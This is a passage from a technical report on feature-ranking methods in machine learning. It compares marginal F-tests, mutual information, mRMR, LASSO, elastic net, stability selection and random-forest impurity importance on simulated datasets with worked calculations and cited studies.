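| x19 | 0.10 | 0.031 | 9.5 | 0.002 | 80% |
| x20 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 2.4 | 0.12 | 29% |

x20 ranks below at least one null feature in about seven datasets out of ten. More data would fix this. The correlation of x20 is a third of that of x18, and the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so x20 would need 90,000 samples to stand out as clearly as x18 does with 10,000.

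Each pair of neighbouring features in the true order also swaps places roughly one time in seven, because the two correlations differ by 0.015 and the standard error of that difference is about 0.014.

The published scores are consistent with this. Chang and colleagues score a ranking by its Spearman correlation with the true order, which is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. The marginal baseline scored 0.995 on the 20 informative features and 0.860 on the top five. With only five features, one swap of neighbours lowers the score to 0.9 and two separate swaps lower it to 0.8, so 0.860 is consistent with one or two swaps per run. On all 40 features the baseline scored 0.902.

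### Where to cut the list

A ranking has no cutoff between real and null features. A p-value threshold adds one, but at 0.05 each null feature has a 1 in 20 chance of passing, so a dataset with 20 nulls will have one false entry on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/40 = 0.00125. This keeps the chance of even one false entry below 5%, but it makes relevant features easier to miss. In "No Interaction", x18 passes in about 92% of datasets, x19 in 44% and x20 in 5% (calculated here).

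The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, also described in scikit-learn's *feature selection* documentation, is more lenient. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and keeps the first k features, where k is the largest number for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.05/40. It is designed to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false entries in the list. In "No Interaction" it selects x19 in about 80% of datasets, x20 in about 25%, and at least one null feature in about 40% (calculated here).

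Guyon and Elisseeff describe an alternative that needs no formula for the p-value. The researcher adds fake features, for example by shuffling the values of real ones, and discards every real feature that ranks below a fake one. The 20 null features in the simulations serve the same purpose.

These corrections move only the cutoff and leave the order of the features unchanged, so a null feature ranked above x20 stays above it.

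### Mutual information

A straight line is a poor summary of many relationships. scikit-learn's *Comparison of F-test and mutual information* gives a small example with 1,000 samples, three features spread evenly between 0 and 1, and

y = x1 + sin(6π·x2) + noise.

The sine term in x2 makes up 84% of the variance of y and x1 makes up 14% (calculated here), so x2 has about six times the marginal importance of x1. The F-test nevertheless ranks x1 first and gives x2 only 0.28 of x1's score, because a wave that rises and falls three times has little overall slope. Mutual information reverses the order, with scores of 1.00 for x2 and 0.36 for x1. Both methods give the third feature, which has no effect on y, a score of 0.

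Mutual information compares how often each combination of feature value and outcome occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated:

I = Σ p(x, y) · log[ p(x, y) / (p(x)·p(y)) ].

It is zero only when the feature and the outcome are independent, so it responds to dependence of any shape. For a numeric feature the probabilities are unknown, and the simplest way to estimate them is binning:

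1. Cut the feature's range into intervals, and the outcome's too if it is numeric.
2. Count the samples in every combination of intervals.
3. Divide the counts by n to get p(x, y), and add up rows and columns to get p(x) and p(y).
4. Put the results into the formula.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 samples are positive, and the lower half of the feature's values contains 300 of the positives. The four combinations of feature half and label have probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, whereas independence would give 0.25 each. The mutual information is 0.6·ln(1.2) + 0.4·ln(0.8) = 0.020.

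If there are too few bins, a wave like the one above averages out inside each bin, and if there are too many, the counts become small and noisy. In *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues chose 20 bins, with about 40 observations in each. A small fluctuation can also push a value into the neighbouring bin and change the result, according to *Parallel mutual information estimation for inferring gene regulatory networks on GPUs*. scikit-learn's *mutual_info_classif* avoids bins by estimating mutual information from the distances between neighbouring samples.

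Mutual information can detect more kinds of dependence than the F-test, but it is less sensitive on "No Interaction". With 20 equal-count bins for the feature and 20 for y, a null feature's estimate averages 0.018, because random unevenness in the counts always looks like a little dependence. That average is the same for every null, so it doesn't affect the ranking. But the estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.0013, and the highest of 20 nulls is typically 0.0024 above the average. The true mutual information of x17 is only 0.0019, so the last four informative features tend to rank among the nulls, whereas the F-test tends to miss only x20. All these figures are this report's own calculations.

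### "Interaction" and the test on squares

In "Interaction", every feature has a true correlation of zero with y, so ranking the features by |r| only reflects sampling error. Chang and colleagues' marginal baseline scored −0.041 on all 40 features, −0.100 on the 20 informative ones and 0.105 on the top five, where the spread across runs was 0.376.

This is a failure of the linear test. Each feature still affects the spread of y, and squaring both columns lets a correlation measure that. Take a pair with switch probability q and write y = x1·x2·z + R, where R is the sum of the other nine terms. Then (calculated here):

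- The average of x1²·y² is 3q + (5.5 − q) = 5.5 + 2q, because x1⁴ averages 3 and R² averages 5.5 − q.
- If x1² and y² were unrelated, the average would be 1 × 5.5, so their covariance is 2q.
- The standard deviation of x1² is √2 and that of y² is 9.92, so their correlation is 2q/14.03, or about 0.14q.

The correlation falls in the true order, from 0.14 for the strongest pair to 0.014 for the weakest. A one-feature test on squares therefore roughly recovers the ranking from data where the ordinary test returned noise. It separates the ranks less clearly than the F-test did on "No Interaction", because neighbouring pairs differ by 0.014, which is no larger than the sampling error, and the weakest pair's correlation is at the noise level.

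Guyon and Elisseeff suggest transforming the feature, for instance by squaring it, and then using an ordinary correlation. That works on the RING data, where the squared distance of x0 from 0.5 has a correlation of −0.21 with the label (calculated here). It finds nothing in "Interaction", because x1² is uncorrelated with y unless y is squared too. Binned mutual information doesn't require guessing the right transformation, and by a rough calculation here it would pick out about the top half of the pairs.

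A more direct approach is to keep the linear test and add products of features as columns. Guyon and Elisseeff recommend this to anyone who suspects that features depend on each other, with as many products as the computer can handle. Forty features give 780 pairwise products. The ten correct products have correlations of 0.43q with y, from 0.43 down to 0.043, and the largest chance correlation among the other 770 is a little under 0.04 (calculated here). Nine of the correct pairs stand out clearly and the tenth is borderline. The researcher has to guess that the interaction is a product of two features, and the number of columns grows with the square of the number of features.

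### XOR

No transformation of a single feature helps with XOR, because the label is independent of each feature alone.

Experiments on small samples show the same pattern. *Learning Non-Linear Feature Maps* (Athanasakis, Shawe-Taylor and Fernandez-Reyes, 2013) used correlation to select features in three datasets, each with 300 samples and 100 features. When the five relevant features acted linearly, 96% of the selected features were relevant. When they acted non-linearly but without interacting, 2% were relevant. On XOR, 10% were relevant, and the correlation filter missed half of the relevant features on average.

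Cohen, Shnitzer and colleagues (2022), in *ManiFeSt*, made the task harder, with 50 samples, 100 binary features and a label equal to the XOR of two of the features. Over 50 random datasets, every existing filter they compared failed except ReliefF. ReliefF also scores one feature at a time, but it compares samples that are near neighbours on all the features, so each feature in the XOR pair influences the other's score.

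### Proxies and suppressors

A marginal test can give a high score to a feature that is only a proxy for a signal. If Q has correlation ρ with x1 and no other link to the outcome y, its correlation with y is ρ times that of x1. Suppose "No Interaction" had a 41st column that was such a proxy, with a correlation of 0.5 with x1. Its correlation with y would be 0.154, level with x11, and it would rank above nine features that are in the rule (calculated here). Its F would be about 244.

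Correcting for multiple tests does not prevent an F-test from selecting proxy features. The test's null hypothesis is that the feature and the outcome are uncorrelated, and this is false for a proxy.

Marginal tests rank suppressors too low, among the nulls, however much they would improve a model. A researcher who uses a marginal test to filter thousands of columns will delete suppressors and XOR features before a network can train on them.

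Features with identical marginal scores can differ greatly in how useful they are together. In an example from Guyon and Elisseeff, two classes are centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and each feature has standard deviation 1 within a class. Either feature alone misclassifies 16% of samples, and the marginal scores don't depend on how the two features are correlated within each class. If they are independent within each class, using both cuts the error to 8% (calculated here). If they are almost perfectly correlated, the second adds almost nothing. If they are strongly anti-correlated, the two together separate the classes almost perfectly.

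### Minimum redundancy, maximum relevance

The usual repair is a method called minimum redundancy maximum relevance, or mRMR, which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2005. Naylor, Poignard and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse minimum Redundancy Maximum Relevance for feature selection*, explain the motive: a ranking by relevance alone tends to fill the top of the list with features that duplicate one another. mRMR builds its list one feature at a time. At each step it adds the feature with the highest value of

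I(Y, X_i) − (average of I(X_s, X_i) over the features X_s already chosen),

a rule that *Maximum Relevance and Minimum Redundancy Feature Selection Methods* (2019) sets out for a marketing platform. The first term is the feature's mutual information with the outcome, and the second is a penalty for overlap.

The redundant pair from earlier shows how this correction works. Let Y = (X1 + X2)/2 + 0.3·X3 + noise, with a correlation of 0.9 between X1 and X2 and a noise variance of 0.26. The relevance is 0.59 for X1 and X2 and 0.04 for X3. mRMR picks X1 first (or X2, since they tie). X2 then scores 0.59 − 0.83 = −0.24, because its overlap with X1 (0.83) exceeds its relevance. X3 has no overlap with X1, so it keeps its score of 0.04 and ranks second (calculated here). X1 and X3 are indeed the right choice for someone who can measure only two features.

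The same arithmetic can produce a wrong ranking. A null feature has no relevance and no overlap, so it scores about 0. At the second step it would rank above X2, which is in the rule.

mRMR ranks suppressors lower than a plain marginal test does. In the example where x1 = s + d, x2 = d and y = s, mRMR chooses x1 first. The relevance of x2 is 0 and its mutual information with x1 is 0.35, so it scores −0.35 and ranks below every null (calculated here). mRMR penalizes x2 for its overlap with x1, which is what makes x2 useful.

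A proxy can still come first if it summarises several true features. Let Y = X1 + X2, and let Q be X1 + X2 plus measurement noise of variance 0.5. Q has a relevance of 0.80, while X1 and X2 each have a relevance of 0.35. mRMR therefore chooses Q first, although Q adds nothing once X1 and X2 are both in the list (calculated here).

As Cohen and colleagues point out, the relevance term still looks at one feature at a time, so the method can't detect interactions. On XOR, every feature has zero relevance, and the first choice is a guess. A better measure of dependence doesn't help. Naylor and colleagues replace mutual information with measures that are zero only under independence, and replace the step-by-step search with a single optimisation that gives each feature a weight. They define a feature as active if the distribution of Y given all the features depends on it, which makes both XOR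 features active. But their derivation shows that a feature can get a positive weight only if its marginal dependence on Y reaches a set threshold, and both XOR features fall below it.

Step-by-step searching is a separate weakness. *High-Dimensional Feature Selection by Feature-Wise Kernelized Lasso* (2012) notes that greedy searches tend to end at a locally optimal set, and that estimates of mutual information are unreliable in small samples. Athanasakis and colleagues tested two searches that score whole sets of features for joint dependence on the label. On XOR, the search that started with no features and added them failed, with 9% of its choices relevant. The search that started with all 100 features and removed them ended with exactly the right two. A search that adds features one at a time has to choose the first on marginal evidence, even if its score can detect interactions later.

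## LASSO and elastic net

A marginal test ignores every feature except the one it is scoring. LASSO fits all the features together in one linear model, so each feature's score depends on what the others already explain. The model predicts y as b1·x1 + b2·x2 + … + bp·xp, and LASSO chooses the coefficients b that minimise

½ · average of (y − prediction)² + λ · (|b1| + |b2| + … + |bp|).

LASSO is ordinary least squares when λ = 0. As the penalty λ grows, the coefficients shrink and reach exactly zero one after another. Elastic net adds a second penalty, ½·λ₂·(b1² + b2² + … + bp²), which shrinks large coefficients but doesn't set any to zero.

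The penalty depends on the units of the inputs. A body weight recorded in grams needs a coefficient a thousand times smaller than the same weight in kilograms, so LASSO would include the gram column with almost no penalty. Dividing each column by its standard deviation removes this problem. The inputs of the two simulations already have variance 1.

### Two ways to read off a ranking

LASSO and elastic net can rank features in two ways. The first sorts them by the size of their coefficients at a single penalty. The second sorts them by the order in which their coefficients reach zero as the penalty increases, with the last to reach zero ranked first. Statisticians usually describe the second method in reverse, starting from a large penalty and noting when each feature enters the model. *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models* uses the second method for both LASSO and elastic net.

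*Autotune* (2025) proves that, for standardised inputs, removing feature j's contribution from the fitted prediction raises the average squared error by b_j² + 2λ|b_j|. Removing the contribution is the same as replacing the feature by its mean, as a zero test does. Because the increase in error grows with |b_j|, ranking features by coefficient size gives the same order as a zero test on the training data.

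### Uncorrelated inputs

If the inputs are standardised and uncorrelated, the objective splits into a separate problem for each feature. Write c_j for the covariance of x_j with y. Expanding the square leaves, for each feature,

½·b² − c_j·b + λ|b|.

For positive b, the slope is b − c_j + λ, which is zero at b = c_j − λ, so this solution is valid only if c_j exceeds λ. By symmetry, the solution for negative b is c_j + λ, which is valid only if c_j is below −λ. If |c_j| is at most λ, the minimum is at zero. This operation, called soft-thresholding, moves the covariance towards zero by λ and stops if it reaches zero.

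Each coefficient therefore becomes zero when λ reaches |c_j|. Since c_j is the marginal correlation times the standard deviation of y, LASSO ranks the features in the same order as their marginal correlations. Elastic net divides the soft-thresholded value by 1 + λ₂, which doesn't change the order. According to *UPS delivers optimal phase diagram in high-dimensional variable selection* (2010), soft-thresholding also holds for a single feature that is uncorrelated with the rest, even if the others are correlated with each other.

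The published scores on "No Interaction" fit this. LASSO and elastic net both scored 0.997 on the 20 informative features and 0.860 on the top five, almost the same as the marginal baseline. On all 40 features, they scored oddly low, at 0.101 and 0.229 respectively.

In a finite table, independent inputs still have small chance correlations, about 0.01 with 10,000 samples. LASSO and the marginal test are then only approximately equivalent, and LASSO ranks features better. The marginal test treats everything the other features contribute as noise, so a null feature's covariance with y has a standard error of √10.5/100 = 0.032. Including the other features in the model reduces the unexplained variance to 10.5 − 7.175 = 3.325 and the standard error to 0.018. LASSO therefore ranks x20 above all 20 nulls in about 70% of datasets, compared with 29% for the marginal test (calculated here).

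Ranking features by the order in which their coefficients vanish doesn't bring this gain at the top of the list. The strongest features enter at penalties between 0.8 and 1, when the model contains little else, so neighbours in the ranking still swap places about one time in seven. Ranking by coefficient size at a small penalty would reduce that to about one in thirty (calculated here). *S-LIME* (2021) shows the same instability on a small example with independent inputs and no noise, where about 20% of LASSO runs with 1,000 samples gave a different order of three variables.

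### "Interaction" and the 780 products

In "Interaction", every feature has zero covariance with y. The average squared error of a linear model is then 5.5 + b1² + … + b40², which is lowest when every coefficient is zero, even without a penalty. More data only brings the estimates closer to zero. In a finite sample, the order in which LASSO's coefficients vanish mostly reflects chance correlations. LASSO scored −0.073 on all 40 features and 0.190 on the top five, with a spread across runs of 0.387.

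Yasenov and Adams-Cohen found the same limitation in November 2026, although they scored features by leave-one-out refitting of an elastic net rather than by its coefficients. Even when given the number of features to select, the method found on average 37% of the active features on interaction data and 52% on other nonlinear data. In 288 of 600 interaction runs they could not compute a rank correlation, probably because the model had set all coefficients to zero. On linear data, elastic net predicted better than all the boosted trees and pretrained models they compared.

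Adding the 780 pairwise products as columns, as for the marginal test, makes the rule in "Interaction" linear, so LASSO can fit it. This leaves 12 samples per column instead of 250, and 1,000 genes would need 499,500 products. Products of independent standard normal features are uncorrelated, so soft-thresholding applies again.

These columns help LASSO more than they help the marginal test, which left the tenth correct product on the borderline. A joint fit reduces the unexplained variance from 5.5 to 1.65. The tenth product's coefficient is 0.1, with a standard error of about 0.016, while the largest coefficient among the 770 wrong products is typically about 0.05. LASSO should therefore rank all ten correct products first in nearly every dataset (calculated here).

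### A proxy that enters first

With correlated inputs, LASSO can rank a proxy above every feature in the rule. Let x1, x2 and e be independent with variance 1, and let

y = x1 + x2 and x3 = (2/3)·x1 + (2/3)·x2 + (1/3)·e.

The variance of x3 is 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 1. Its covariance with y is 4/3, compared with 1 for x1 and for x2, so x3 enters the model first, at λ = 4/3. As λ decreases, the coefficient of x3 grows as 4/3 − λ, and the covariance of x1 with the residual is 1 − (2/3)(4/3 − λ). x1 and x2 enter only when λ reaches 1/3, where this covariance equals λ. Below λ = 1/3, the coefficients are 1 − 3λ for x1 and x2, and 3λ for x3.

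| Feature | Correlation with y | Vanishes at λ = | Coefficient at λ = 0.25 | Coefficient at λ = 0.1 | Conditional importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| x2 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| x3 (proxy) | 0.94 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0 |

All the values in the table are calculated here. The conditional importance of x1 is the part of x1 that x2 and x3 cannot recover. Subtracting (2/3)·x2 from x3 leaves (2/3)·x1 + (1/3)·e, which explains 80% of the variance in x1. Dropping x1 therefore loses 0.2, while dropping x3 loses nothing.

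The marginal test and the order in which coefficients vanish both rank x3 first. Coefficient size gives the right order only at penalties below 1/6. x3 keeps a nonzero coefficient until the penalty reaches zero, so no positive penalty makes LASSO select exactly x1 and x2. LASSO uses x3 because a coefficient of 1 on x3 supplies two thirds of x1 and two thirds of x2, which would take coefficients totaling 4/3 if x1 and x2 were used directly.

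Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, turn this comparison of costs into a general rule, the irrepresentable condition. For each irrelevant feature, fit a regression on the relevant features and add up its coefficients, flipping the sign of any whose feature has a negative effect on y. The total must lie strictly between −1 and 1. In matrix form,

|C21 · C11⁻¹ · sign(β)| < 1,

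where C11 holds the correlations among the relevant features, C21 holds those between irrelevant and relevant ones, and β holds the true coefficients. Zhao and Yu prove that, apart from a technical boundary case, LASSO recovers the right features and signs with growing data if and only if this holds.

In Zhao and Yu's example, the total for x3 is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, so the condition fails. They simulated 1,000 samples with y = 2·x1 + 3·x2 + noise, and LASSO picked x3 first and never dropped it. When they changed the first coefficient to −2, the total became −2/3 + 2/3 = 0, and with a suitable penalty LASSO set x3 to zero. The correlations between the inputs were the same in both runs, so the condition can't be checked from the inputs alone.

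Uncorrelated inputs always meet the condition. Zhao and Yu tested how often correlated inputs meet it by drawing random correlation matrices like those of independent features measured on only as many samples as there are features. The condition held for 22% of the matrices with 32 features, 8 of them relevant, and for none of those with 256 features, 64 of them relevant.

### False discoveries with independent inputs

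*False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) shows that LASSO can rank null features above true ones even when all inputs are independent. One of its simulations has 1,010 samples and 1,000 independent normal features, 200 of which have a coefficient of 4, with noise of variance 1. Over 100 repetitions, LASSO selected an average of only 32 true features before the first null one. By the time it had selected all 200, about 15% of the selected features were null. In the same simulation, the 200 largest ordinary least squares coefficients almost certainly belong to the true features.

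Their theorem covers independent normal inputs, with the number of samples and the number of true features both growing in proportion to the total number of features. For any share of true features found, it gives a minimum share of false features among those selected. This minimum depends only on the ratio of samples to features and the fraction of features that are relevant, so neither stronger effects nor removing the noise lowers it. *The Complete Lasso Tradeoff Diagram* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) later mapped exactly which combinations of errors and power LASSO can reach.

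Su and colleagues attribute LASSO's false discoveries to shrinkage. When half the true features have entered, λ is still large, so every coefficient in the model is far too small. Much of each feature's effect therefore stays in the residual, where it acts as extra noise, and some null features correlate with it by chance.

They note that marginal regression has the same fault. In their simulation, a true feature's marginal score has mean 4 and a standard deviation of 4·√(199/1010) = 1.8, so the mean is about 2.3 standard deviations above zero. The largest of 800 null scores is typically more than 3 standard deviations from zero (calculated here).

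The problem is smaller when there are few true features or many samples. With 18 true features among 1,000, 250 samples and no noise, LASSO ranked every true feature first in 75% of repetitions. "No Interaction" has 250 samples per feature. When x1 enters at a penalty near 1, a null feature's chance covariance with y is only about 0.03, so null features can outrank only the weakest informative features.

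Ranking features by coefficient size, instead of by the order in which they enter the model, avoids much of the damage from shrinkage. *A Power Analysis for Model-X Knockoffs with $\ell_p$-Regularized Statistics* (Weinstein, Su and colleagues, 2020) simulated 100 samples with 200 features, 20 of them relevant. With at most 10% false discoveries, ranking by order of entry found 45% of the relevant features, while coefficient size at a cross-validated penalty found 95%. That penalty is small enough that the relevant features' coefficients have recovered from the shrinkage, while most of the others remain small.

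*Empirical Bayes Variable Selection with Lasso Statistics in the AMP Framework* (Hidmi and Weinstein, 2026) is the latest refinement of this ranking. It sorts features by the estimated probability that a coefficient of that value belongs to a feature with no effect. In an example where 10% of 10,000 features have effects, centred on 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1, this ranking beats coefficient size, which beats order of entry. Part of the gain probably comes from using the sign, which sorting by size ignores. Nearly all the effects are positive, so a negative coefficient is more likely to be noise than a positive one of the same size. Hidmi and Weinstein also prove that the penalty with the lowest estimation error gives the best ranking, which supports choosing the penalty by cross-validation. All these results assume independent normal inputs and a linear rule.

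### Choosing one feature from a correlated group

The LASSO path explains the arbitrary picks from correlated groups in the gene experiment of Chen and colleagues. Take two standardised features with correlation ρ whose covariances with y are h1 and h2, with h1 the larger. The solution in *A Comparison of Hamming Errors of Representative Variable Selection Methods* (2022) implies that the first enters at λ = h1 and the second later, after λ has fallen by a further

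(h1 − h2) / (1 − ρ).

In the redundant pair with Y = (X1 + X2)/2 + 0.3·X3 + noise and ρ = 0.9, X1 and X2 both have a true covariance of 0.95 with Y. With 1,000 samples, the two estimates can easily differ by 0.01 by chance, so which feature enters first depends on the sample. LASSO magnifies this difference tenfold, so one feature enters at a penalty of about 0.95 and the other at about 0.85. At ρ = 0.99, the factor is 100.

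Elastic net reduces this effect by giving a smaller penalty when a weight is split between two features than when one feature takes all of it. Two coefficients of 0.5 have the same absolute sum as one coefficient of 1, but half the sum of squares. The factor 1/(1 − ρ) becomes 1/(1 − ρ/(1 + λ₂)), which at ρ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.5 is 2.5 instead of 10 (calculated here).

The same sharing gives more weight to proxies. In the example with x3, least squares gives coefficients of 1, 1 and 0. A squared penalty alone, with λ₂ = 0.1, changes them to 0.66, 0.66 and 0.42 (calculated here). Elastic net is therefore a good choice when all the correlated features should be selected, but a poor one for telling a feature from its proxy.

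LASSO and elastic net coefficients do not measure conditional importance. For a linear rule, a feature's conditional importance is its squared coefficient times the share of its variance that the other features cannot predict. In the redundant pair, X2 predicts 81% of the variance of X1, so X1 ranks below X3 in conditional importance even though X1 has the larger coefficient (0.5 against 0.3).

### Stability selection

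Another response to unstable rankings is to run LASSO many times on parts of the data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, propose this procedure:

1. Draw a random half of the samples.
2. Run LASSO on it and record which features it selects.
3. Repeat about 100 times.
4. Rank the features by how often LASSO selected them, and keep those above a threshold, typically between 60% and 90%.

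"Stability Selection" (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2010) tested LASSO on a bacterial dataset with 115 samples and 4,088 genes. All but six genes were shuffled across the samples, so that only those six could be related to the outcome. The LASSO model chosen by cross-validation included 14 shuffled genes. Only three of the six real genes stood out on the LASSO path, but at least four did when genes were ranked by how often LASSO selected them across random subsamples.

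The method also limits the expected number of false selections to

q² / [(2π − 1)·p],

where q is the average number of features selected per run, π is the threshold and p is the number of features. The proof assumes that LASSO is at least as good as random guessing and that all irrelevant features are statistically interchangeable, which holds in both simulations. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) develops a variant that uses both halves of each random split.

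The guarantee suits long feature lists in which few features are relevant. "No Interaction" has 40 features, so limiting expected false selections to 1 at a 90% threshold requires q² ≤ 32, or fewer than six features per run. At most six features can then pass the threshold, although 20 are relevant. With the 780 products added to "Interaction", the same limit allows about 25 columns per run, enough for all ten correct products (calculated here).

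Subsampling doesn't correct an error that LASSO makes in every subsample. In the example with x3, LASSO makes the same wrong choice on each half of the data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised LASSO therefore adds a second source of randomness by raising the penalty on some randomly chosen features in each run.

Suppose each feature's penalty is independently made five times higher in half of the runs. LASSO can drop the proxy x3 when its penalty is raised and those of x1 and x2 are not both raised, which happens in 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 of runs. With enough data and a small base penalty, it selects x1 and x2 in every run but x3 in only 5/8 of them (calculated here). Keeping only features selected in at least 90% of runs then removes x3. In a published simulation with a similar proxy, 200 samples and 200 features, randomised LASSO selected the two relevant features nearly always and the proxy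 much less often.

Redundant features cause the opposite problem. If LASSO picks X1 in half of the subsamples and X2 in the other half, stability selection with a 60% threshold drops both. *Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) criticises stability selection for this reason. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's framework can partly solve the problem by counting how often LASSO selects at least one member of a group, but this requires knowing the groups in advance.

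The subsampling in stability selection cannot make a linear model detect interactions. Athanasakis and colleagues included stability selection with LASSO in their small-sample tests. On the linear data, every feature it selected was relevant, but it found only two of the five relevant features. On the XOR data, it found 13% of the relevant features, and 13% of its selections were relevant.

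## Random-forest importance

A linear model can use an interaction only if someone supplies the product as a column. A decision tree can build interactions from the original columns by splitting on x1 and then treating x2 differently on each side of the split. A random forest averages the predictions of several hundred such trees. Its usual feature score, impurity importance, is a by-product of training and takes almost no extra computation.

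### Growing the trees and adding up the credit

The standard algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), grows a tree for a numeric outcome as follows:

1. Put all the training samples into one group, called a node.
2. Try every threshold on every candidate feature. Each threshold divides the node into two parts. Calculate how far the variance of y falls when each part gets its own mean.
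3. Make the split with the largest fall.
4. Repeat in both new nodes until they are too small to split or contain only one value of y.

The final nodes are the leaves, and the tree predicts the mean of y in the leaf where a sample lands. A random forest makes its trees differ by training each one on a bootstrap sample (rows drawn at random with replacement) and considering only a random subset of the features at each split.

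A feature's impurity importance in one tree is a sum over the nodes that split on it. Each node contributes its share of the samples times the fall in variance from the split. The forest's importance for the feature is the average of this sum over its trees. Suppose a tree has eight samples with outcomes 1, 1, 3, 3, 6, 6, 10 and 10. The first split, on x1, separates the four low values from the four high ones. Both later splits use x2.

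| Node | Share of samples | Variance before | Variance after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight, split on x1 | 1 | 11.5 | 2.5 | 9 to x1 |
| 1, 1, 3, 3, split on x2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 to x2 |
| 6, 6, 10, 10, split on x2 | 1/2 | 4 | 0 | 2 to x2 |

So x1 scores 9 and x2 scores 2.5, which add up to the full variance of 11.5. For a yes/no outcome, most software uses the Gini index instead of the variance. With two classes, the Gini index is twice the variance of the 0/1 label, so the ranking stays the same.

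### What the score estimates

In *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, Scornet (2020) proves that the scores in any one tree add up to the variance of y minus the tree's training error. This result does not determine how the total is divided among the features.

The division is clean in one case. If the inputs are independent and the rule is a sum of one-feature functions plus noise, each feature's importance converges to the variance of its own function, provided the trees have limited depth and enough data. For "No Interaction" this target would be the true value, q_d². (The theorem assumes noise that doesn't depend on the inputs, which the random switches violate, but the target is the natural one.)

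Reaching the target takes a lot of data. For a linear rule with uniform inputs, Scornet shows that each split halves the range of the feature with the largest product of coefficient and remaining range. With the coefficients of "No Interaction", a tree that could always choose among all the features would split once on each of x1 to x10 before returning to x1 or reaching x11. Ten levels of splits cut 10,000 samples into about 1,000 nodes of ten samples each (calculated here). The weak features therefore get most of their splits in tiny nodes, or in nodes where the random subset leaves out the strong ones, so the ranking should be good at the top and poor at the bottom.

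If the trees are grown until every leaf holds a single sample, training error is zero, so the importance scores add up to the full variance of y, including noise. In "No Interaction", noise accounts for 32% of the variance, so 32% of the total importance would come from fitting noise. Scornet advises never using impurity importance from fully grown trees, but common software grows classification trees fully by default.

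When features interact, even a perfect tree does not give unique importance scores. Scornet's example is Y = 4α·X1·X2 + noise with uniform inputs, where the two features play identical roles. Splitting first on X1 lowers the variance by 0.25α², and splitting both halves on X2 then lowers it by 0.3125α² (calculated here from his formula), so the feature used second gets more credit. An equally good tree that splits first on X2 reverses the ranking. Averaging over many trees restores the tie, so the number of trees matters for the ranking here even when a single tree already predicts well. Ranking features by how early the trees use them is therefore also unreliable when features interact.

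### Why null features collect credit

A split never raises the training variance, so splitting on a null feature either increases its importance or leaves it unchanged. Continuous null features tend to gain more than yes/no ones. If a node near the bottom of a tree holds two samples with different outcomes, a continuous null feature always separates them because its two values differ, while a yes/no null feature with even odds does so only half the time. Higher in the tree, the algorithm can split a continuous feature between any two neighbouring values, and it keeps the threshold that happens to reduce variance most. The same mechanism favours categorical features with many categories.

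Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, bound the damage. ("MDI", mean decrease in impurity, is another name for impurity importance.) Let G be the summed importance of all noise features in a tree, d the maximum depth, m the minimum number of samples in a leaf, n the number of samples and p the number of features. Then the expected value of G, even for the worst tree of that shape, is at most

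C · d · log(np) / m,

where C is a constant. The proof counts opportunities for luck. Each node is a box cut out by at most d splits, and n samples with p features allow at most about (np)^d different boxes. The largest chance gain among that many boxes grows with the logarithm of their number, d·log(np), and shrinks with the number of samples in each box.

Since C is unknown, the formula is useful mainly for comparing settings. With 10,000 samples and 40 features, raising the minimum leaf size from 1 to 100 lowers the bound about 200-fold in balanced trees. Increasing the number of features from 40 to 1,000 raises it by only a quarter (both figures calculated here), so leaf size is the setting to change first. The theorem assumes that the noise features are independent of the relevant ones, so it doesn't cover proxies.

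Neither simulation by Chang and colleagues can expose the bias between feature types. All 40 inputs are continuous and have the same distribution, so every null feature gets the same importance on average, and adding a constant to every null feature's importance rarely changes the ranking. A table that mixes age, sex and postcode is a much harder test.

### The out-of-bag correction

A bootstrap sample leaves out about a third of the rows. These out-of-bag samples played no part in growing the tree, and Li and colleagues use them to correct the score. (Permuting a feature's values in the same samples gives the forest's other standard score, which is a shuffle test.)

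Li and colleagues base their correction on another way of writing impurity importance. As a sample moves down the tree, the mean of y in its node changes at every split. In the small tree above, a sample with y = 10 starts at the overall mean of 5, moves to 8 after the split on x1 and to 10 after the split on x2, so x1 contributes +3 to its prediction and x2 contributes +2. They prove that a feature's impurity importance equals the average, over the training samples, of its contribution times y. For x1, the contribution is −3 for the four low samples and +3 for the four high ones, which gives (3 × 32 − 3 × 8)/8 = 9, as before.

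The formula uses the training outcomes twice, first to set the contributions and then to score them. The corrected score, MDI-oob, keeps the same contributions but averages over the out-of-bag samples. A null feature's contributions are unrelated to the out-of-bag outcomes, so its score is about zero on average and can be negative.

Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 samples with 50 discrete features, whose number of distinct values rose from 2 for the first feature to 51 for the last. The five relevant features were all among the ten with the fewest values, which is the worst case for impurity importance. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen relevant feature ranks above a randomly chosen noise feature, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

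| Score | Yes/no outcome, leaf size 1 | Numeric outcome, leaf size 1 | Yes/no outcome, leaf size 100 | Numeric outcome, leaf size 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Variance falls recomputed on out-of-bag samples | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

With deep trees, impurity importance almost always ranked the noise features above the relevant ones. Just recomputing each node's drop in variance on the out-of-bag samples hardly helped, because that drop is still never negative. Even the corrected score barely beat guessing on the numeric task, because that task had 100 times more noise than signal.

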